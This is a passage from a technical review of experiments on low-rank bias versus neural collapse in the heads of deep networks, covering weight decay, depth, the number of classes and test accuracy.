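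They conclude that the network discards directions irrelevant to the task. But the loss covered only masked positions, where the input was always the zero vector, so the training signal depended on how often each token occurred and not on their order. The two kinds of sequences had different token frequencies, which could explain the difference in rank.

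## Rank measured in trained networks

To test low-rank bias on real images, researchers put a head of several fully connected layers without skip connections on top of a ResNet-20 backbone. The backbone's output takes the place of the free features in the deep UFM, and the head takes the place of the last $L$ layers.

### Heads trained with weight decay

Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of this kind with squared error and ReLU heads 64 units wide. At first they copied the deep UFM by penalising the backbone's output and the head's weights, but not the backbone's own weights. They then switched to ordinary weight decay on all the weights. CIFAR-10 and MNIST both have ten classes, so the class means would have rank 10 under collapse. Each row gives the range over five runs:

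| Dataset | Penalty on | Head layers | Weight decay | Learning rate | Rank of class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | features and head | 4 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 5 to 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | all weights | 5 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 8 to 9 (third layer) |
| MNIST | all weights | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 5 to 7 (third layer) |

In the first row, the penalty on the features is only 0.000005, but it applies to every example separately. With 5,000 examples per class, it adds as much to the loss as a penalty of 0.025 on a single copy of each class mean.

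The networks in the first row consistently reached a lower loss than the collapsed solution. In each run, all the intermediate layers had the same rank, and gradient descent again found the graph solution. The features of a real backbone therefore behave much like free features when the penalty is applied in the same place as in the theory.

On CIFAR-10, the class means lost rank only when weight decay was high. The value in the table is 160 times the 0.0005 common for image networks. On MNIST, low rank was easy to reach and collapse was difficult to find. The rank was lower than on CIFAR-10 even though weight decay was half as strong. In one MNIST run, the inner products of the class means matched those of the graph solution.

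On both datasets, the features in every layer of the head shrank to their class means, so the networks differed from neural collapse only in how they arranged those means. The arrangement also differed in the last hidden layer, where the singular values were too unequal for the means to form an orthogonal frame.

The rank was lowest in the middle of the head. On CIFAR-10, the effective ranks of the five layers were 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73. Jacot's networks had a similar bottleneck, but in deep UFMs of moderate size the rank usually stays constant until the last ReLU. The difference may arise because ordinary weight decay does not penalise the backbone's output directly, so high-rank features incur a smaller penalty where they enter the head.

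Súkeník and colleagues also varied the weight decay, learning rate and head width, with two to four runs per value. With the penalty on features and head, the average rank on CIFAR-10 fell clearly as weight decay increased and less clearly as the learning rate increased. With ordinary weight decay, a stronger penalty also lowered the rank on MNIST, but the learning rate had no clear effect, partly because training diverged when it was too high. The effect of width was hard to interpret because a wider head also holds a larger share of the network's weights.

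Garrod and Keating ran similar experiments with cross-entropy, for which collapse has rank 9. They used a linear head with three layers, and penalties of 0.005 on its weights and 0.000001 on the features. With 5,000 examples per class, the feature penalty on each class mean adds up to 0.005, the same as the weight penalty. They counted the singular values above $10^{-6}$ and found four on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. Both solutions had a lower loss than collapse, as did low-rank solutions with a four-layer ReLU head.

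They also found low rank with ordinary weight decay of 0.01 and a three-layer head, and the mean logits did not form a simplex. In most cases they show a single run, which they describe as representative when weight decay is high. They used batches of 10,000 examples to approximate full gradient descent, but other batch sizes also led to low rank under strong weight decay.

### Heads trained without weight decay

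In their 2026 experiments, Garrod and colleagues removed weight decay. For each setting, they trained five ResNet-20 models with a ReLU head on cross-entropy and measured the effective rank of the class-mean logits. In one series, they varied the depth of the head from one to eight layers, with a width of 50 units. In the other, they varied its width from 50 to 200 units, with a depth of three layers.

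With a single layer, the effective rank was about 9 on both datasets, the same as under neural collapse. It fell as the head got deeper, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Wider heads generally had a higher effective rank. Both trends match the deep UFM and cannot come from an explicit penalty.

The networks reached almost 100% training accuracy early on, so even the low-rank ones fit the training data. But they may not have been close to their limiting direction. With 50,000 examples in batches of 10,000, an epoch has only five steps, so the 4,000 epochs on MNIST amount to 20,000 steps. The seven-layer deep UFM whose final rank remained uncertain was trained for ten times as many.

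Measuring the rank of the logits can also fail to detect low-rank features in a ReLU head. In the ten-class graph solution, the intermediate layers have rank 5, but the logits are close to the identity matrix and have an effective rank of about 10. The measured decline is in the rank of the logits themselves, which is closer to what the linear model predicts.

The deep UFM does not account for dataset difficulty, because its loss does not depend on the inputs. Yet networks trained on MNIST had lower ranks than those trained on CIFAR-10, both with ordinary weight decay and with none. The exception is Garrod and Keating's comparison, where CIFAR-10 had the lower rank. It used a single run per dataset and a direct penalty on the features, the setting closest to the deep UFM. The dataset may matter more when the penalty on the features depends on how difficult they are for the backbone to produce,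 but none of these studies tested that explanation.

In the original neural collapse experiments of Papyan and colleagues, most networks had skip connections, and VGG, a convolutional network without them, came least close to collapse. Garrod and colleagues suggest that skip connections may therefore be one reason collapse is so common in practice.

### Measurements of all features

Ten class means span at most ten dimensions, however wide the layer is, but the features of all the examples can span many more because features can vary within a class. A large drop in feature rank therefore doesn't show that the rank has fallen to that of neural collapse, or below it.

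The best-known early study is *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, which Huh and colleagues first released in 2021. As Súkeník and colleagues summarise it, the matrix of inner products between different examples' features in the second-to-last layer had a lower effective rank in deeper networks, both before and after training. Depth alone can thus lower the rank of random features, so a low rank after training may not be a result of training. The networks in which Huh and colleagues measured exact ranks were fairly shallow, and the ranks were far above that of collapse. They did not test whether collapse is optimal.

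Other studies found collapse in the intermediate layers of classifiers. Garrod and colleagues cite work by Parker and colleagues, among others, as evidence that collapse appears even with little or no weight decay. These findings are compatible with the low-rank results, since collapse can be a local optimum and wide layers make it easier to reach. But they show that some deep classifiers do not usually learn low-rank class means.

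Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, looked for a similar structure in networks that predict continuous numbers. They called a layer collapsed if nearly all the variance of its features lay in as many directions as the network had outputs. They also checked that these directions matched the targets and the weights, and that a linear map could predict the targets from the features. The networks included eight-layer plain networks trained to imitate the control of simulated robots, and ResNets trained to estimate a person's age or to predict the speed and steering angle of a car. Several of the last layers were collapsed in every network.

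When the outputs were redundant, the features had fewer dimensions than there were outputs. In one dataset, the targets are four measurements of the same program's running time, which are so strongly correlated that their rank is about 1. The stable rank of the features in the collapsed layers matched that of the targets. It also matched for artificial targets that had ten outputs but rank 2.

This is the regression counterpart of neural collapse rather than of the graph solution, because the features kept every direction needed to fit the targets and dropped only the rest.

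Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured a different kind of effective rank. They first multiply the inner products of the features by a factor that depends on the size of the network's weights. They then count, in a smoothed way, the directions that are still large enough to matter. Unlike the entropy formula, this measure can be zero. The table shows some of their results for plain networks with nine hidden layers, trained on MNIST:

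| Layer | Hidden width 64 | Hidden width 512 | Hidden width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 713 | 710 | 704 |
| 4 | 61 | 85 | 59 |
| 5 | 23 | 33 | 22 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The later layers use only 12 to 15 directions, slightly more than the number of classes, even when they have 4,096 units. This is what one would expect if the features were approaching their class means. It is not evidence that the class means have lower rank than they would under collapse.

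Their results for ResNets on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret. The effective rank of the input layer is 384 in a ResNet-20, 17 in a ResNet-44 and 0 in a ResNet-56, even though all these networks receive the same images. The drop must therefore come from how the measure weights the features. In the largest network, which has 110 layers, most of the later layers also have an effective rank of 0, and part of that decline may have the same cause.

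A very low feature rank can also mean that training has failed. In Gowda and Mittal's study of 4,084 small networks, only 0.9% of the runs whose features stayed near rank 1 in at least one layer reached a training loss below 0.001, compared with 35% of the runs that kept a high rank throughout and 83% of those that fell to a low rank and then recovered. After adjustment for depth, optimizer, activation function and other settings, the odds of reaching that loss were still 4.6 times as high for the recovering runs as for the high-rank ones. Gowda and Mittal used the final rank to sort the runs, so this is an association rather than a prediction, but it shows that training can succeed despite a temporary loss of rank.

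### Measurements of weight matrices

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values of weight matrices in networks as they were trained for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. In all four tasks, the large singular values grew disproportionately, and the effective rank of the weights fell. Weight decay strengthened this effect.

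The growth pattern resembles the rich-get-richer effect in deep linear networks. But Yunis did not find the alignment between neighbouring layers that balanced linear networks have and that several theories assume. Without it, the rank of a single weight matrix is a weaker guide to the rank of the features or of the whole function, and the equations for balanced layers do not apply directly.

Rangamani and Unal found a similar effect of weight decay in their regression networks. For the driving task, they trained ResNet-18 models with weight decay between 0 and 0.005. The model with the strongest penalty had collapsed layers and weight matrices of lower stable rank. With weight decay of 0.0005 or less, the layers did not collapse, although both training and test loss were low. On artificial data, weight decay of 0.001 was too strong, producing collapsed layers but a worse fit.

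### The number of classes

Every real dataset that Súkeník and colleagues, Garrod and Keating, and Garrod and colleagues used in their experiments has ten classes. They varied $K$ only in the simplified model. The evidence from real images therefore supports the effect of depth on rank, but does not test whether low-rank bias gets stronger with more classes.

Ten classes are also too few to distinguish the graph solution from the paired arrangement by rank. At 100 classes they would be far apart:

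| Arrangement | Rank for $K=10$ | Rank for $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse, squared error | 10 | 100 |
| Collapse, cross-entropy | 9 | 99 |
| Paired arrangement | 5 | 50 |
| Graph solution | 5 | 23 |
| Circle | 2 | 2 |

The graph solution for 100 classes combines a 14-vertex graph, which covers 91 classes, with nine separately collapsed classes. The ranks refer to the layers before the last ReLU for the graph solution, and to the logits for the paired arrangement and the circle.

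A test with more classes would have to separate the effect of the number of classes, $K$, from that of task difficulty. Going from CIFAR-10 to a dataset with 100 classes changes the images as well as $K$, and the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 shows how much the images can matter. One could instead train the same head on subsets of a single dataset, with 10, 20, 50 and 100 of its classes and the same number of examples per class. The layers would have to be wide enough for collapse at every $K$, because a head 50 units wide could not represent a 100-class simplex.

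Datasets with many classes often contain more examples of some classes than of others. Garrod and Keating proved that this imbalance alone does not remove the low-rank bias in a head with linear layers. They considered data in which every class has one of two sizes. With at least four classes, weak enough weight decay and enough layers, a lower-rank arrangement has a lower loss than the arrangement that replaces the simplex in the single-layer model.

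The regression experiments come closest to varying $K$ outside the classification model, because target rank plays a similar role. Gowda and Mittal used target ranks from 1 to 64, and Rangamani and Unal's networks had between one and ten outputs. The researchers tested whether the network fitted the targets or recovered their rank, but not whether a higher target rank makes solutions below that rank more likely.

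### Rank and test accuracy

Garrod and colleagues compared the test accuracy of 45 MNIST models with different head depths and widths. Models with lower effective rank were generally less accurate, though there were exceptions. This trend agrees with their earlier argument that low-rank solutions increase confidence while reducing discrimination.

Lower-rank solutions separate the classes less. If the logits of ten classes have a total norm of 1, the smallest gap between a correct logit and any other is 0.33 under collapse, 0.22 in the paired arrangement and only 0.027 on the circle. In simulations of the deep UFM, networks that ended at rank $r$ had nearly the same gap as single-layer models restricted to a width of $r$. Those narrow models end in softmax codes, the arrangements with the largest possible gap when the class vectors must fit into fewer than $K-1$ dimensions. So having fewer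 dimensions reduces the gap even if training uses them as well as possible.

Comparing the 45 models does not prove that low rank caused the errors, because the models also differ in depth and width, which can affect accuracy in ways other than through rank. For example, a deeper head might both lower the rank and make training less reliable, even if rank had no effect on accuracy.

Other work associates low rank with better generalisation. Yunis studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise, and found that the effective rank of the weights fell during this transition. The singular values also evolved differently when the labels were random, which left no general pattern to learn.

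Li and Xu give a theoretical reason. They bound the generalization gap, the difference between test and training loss. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and some technical conditions, their bound is

$$\text{gap}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_l (d_l+d_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d_l$ is the width of layer $l$, and $r_{l-1}$ is their effective rank for the features that enter it. If the features use few directions, most of the weights in the next layer have little influence on the output, and the network has less freedom to fit accidental details of the training data.

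Their ResNets followed this pattern on CIFAR-10. As depth increased from 20 to 110 layers, the measured complexity fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, and the gap in error shrank from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. On MNIST, the complexity of the plain networks fell steadily with width, but the gap showed no clear trend. The complexity values are too large to give a useful guarantee. With 50,000 examples and a constant of 1, a complexity of 2.6 million gives a bound of about 7, while the error rate cannot exceed 1. Only the trend is informative, and depth may have improved the ResNets for other reasons.

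The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different parts of the features. Suppose a layer is 64 units wide and its centred features have nine singular values of 1, from differences between ten classes, and 55 of 0.2, from differences within the classes. The effective rank is 48. If the within-class differences disappear, it falls to 9, and the classes stay as far apart as before. To fall further, from 9 to 5, the class means have to share fewer directions.

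Generalization can therefore improve as rank falls to its level at collapse, then get worse as rank falls further. Garrod and colleagues similarly note that networks with random weights can have high effective rank and still classify poorly, while collapse has a comparatively low rank and gave the best accuracy among the solutions they observed.

The best rank also depends on the task. One dimension is enough for the four running times, which measure nearly the same thing, and more dimensions could only add noise. Ten classes that all differ equally from one another need nine dimensions to stay equally far apart. Low rank isn't required for good test performance, since Rangamani and Unal's driving models with little weight decay reached a low test loss without collapsed layers.

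None of these studies followed both effects in the same networks. A direct test would be to train many classifiers with the same architecture and settings, then compare those that end in collapse with those that end at lower rank because of their random starting weights. Garrod and colleagues propose using the low-rank solutions as a control group. Earlier studies compared collapsed networks with less-trained ones, which makes it hard to separate the benefit of collapse from that of longer training.
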